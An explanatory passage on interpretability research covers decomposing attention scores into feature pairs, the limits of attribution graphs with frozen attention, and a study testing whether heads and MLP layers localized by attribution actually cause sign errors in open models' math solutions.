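If B is an attention head, A may affect it by changing where it attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to explain this at Anthropic. They use sparse autoencoders to approximate the residual stream as a sum of recognisable features. Before the softmax, an attention score depends on the product of two such sums, so it splits into one term for each pair of features. Leaving out the constant scale,

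$$\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} q_m k_n\, f_m W_{QK} f_n^{\top} + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $q_m$ and $k_n$ are the activations of features at the attending and attended positions, and $f_m$ and $f_n$ are their directions. For B, the largest term might pair the feature "France is likely next" at "of" with the feature "French landmark" at "Tower". The researcher could then remove the first feature from B's query and see whether B attends less to "Tower".

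Kamath and colleagues tested such an explanation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and a second group does when they don't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the first group's attention scores and lowers the second's. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature in the heads' queries and strengthened a "red" one, the attention shifted and the answer changed to "No".

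McDougall and colleagues had earlier split head 10.7's attention score by component. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 contributed most to the head's higher score for "Mary" than for the first "John". But slightly more than half of their contribution came from outside the direction that raises Mary's logit. So, as on web text, the head's query seems to use something besides the prediction.

Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another, treated attention weights as constants. This kept the effects linear but left out why a head attended to one position rather than another. If A affects B only by changing where B attends, such a graph has no link between them, and a real filter looks like a fixed bias. For example, the graph would miss the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend.

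The new method explains attention scores, but the softmax makes the attention at each position depend on the scores at all of them. B may therefore attend less to "Tower" because another position's score has risen, even if every term at "Tower" stays the same. The researchers can inspect the scores at all positions, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter.

Freezing attention can still be a useful control. In one experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change the attention of roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get a given effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many, probably because later heads could no longer compensate.

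### A top-ranked head that changed almost nothing

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) shows why attribution needs a causal test. It examines mathematical solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The main experiments cover determinants and integration by parts in five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers replayed each solution up to the sign and measured the written sign's lead over the other sign.

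In Qwen-2.5-72B, head 77.44 had the highest direct attribution on determinant errors, adding 0.36 logits to the wrong sign's lead. On 147 new errors, that lead averaged 5.19 logits. Ablating the head lowered the lead by only 0.17 logits and did not change the sign in any case. The highest-ranked head can still have a small effect, and the attribution already implied one here, since 0.36 logits is about 7% of the lead.

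The attributions were less accurate in two other models. In Phi-4, head 36.33 seemed to add 2.89 logits to the wrong sign's lead on determinants, but ablating it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. In Gemma-3-27B, head 60.4 had almost no direct attribution, but ablating it raised the wrong sign's lead by 0.51 logits on new integration problems. This contradicts the paper's claim that no single head moves the lead by more than 0.46. The head acts through later MLP layers, so it may belong to a filter that direct attribution would miss.

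The MLP layers had larger effects in some models. In Qwen, removing the part of five MLP layers' outputs that favours one sign over the other lowered the wrong sign's lead by 2.52 logits and changed the sign in 24 of the 147 cases. Doing the same to random sets of five layers changed the sign in about two cases. In Phi-4, removing this part from the chosen layers lowered the lead by 0.19 on determinants, while removing it from random sets lowered the lead by 2.70 on average.

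Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether their intervention affected only mistakes. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting a "minus" direction changed 35% of the wrong minus signs on determinants. It also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs, but none of 72 correct plus signs. Testing only the errors would not have shown that the direction represents "minus" rather than "wrong".

Fixed pushes can be separated from responsive ones by comparing each layer's attribution when the model wrote plus with its attribution when the model wrote minus. Layer 75 in Qwen favours minus in both cases, by 0.72 and 1.74 logits on errors, so its direction is fixed but its strength varies. Layer 79 in Llama favours whichever sign the model writes.

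Layer 77 in Qwen pushes hardest against this tendency to write minus when the model writes plus, and the researchers call it a rescue layer. It could be filtering layer 75, or both layers could be responding to the same earlier signal. Changing layer 75's output only in layer 77's input would help distinguish these explanations.
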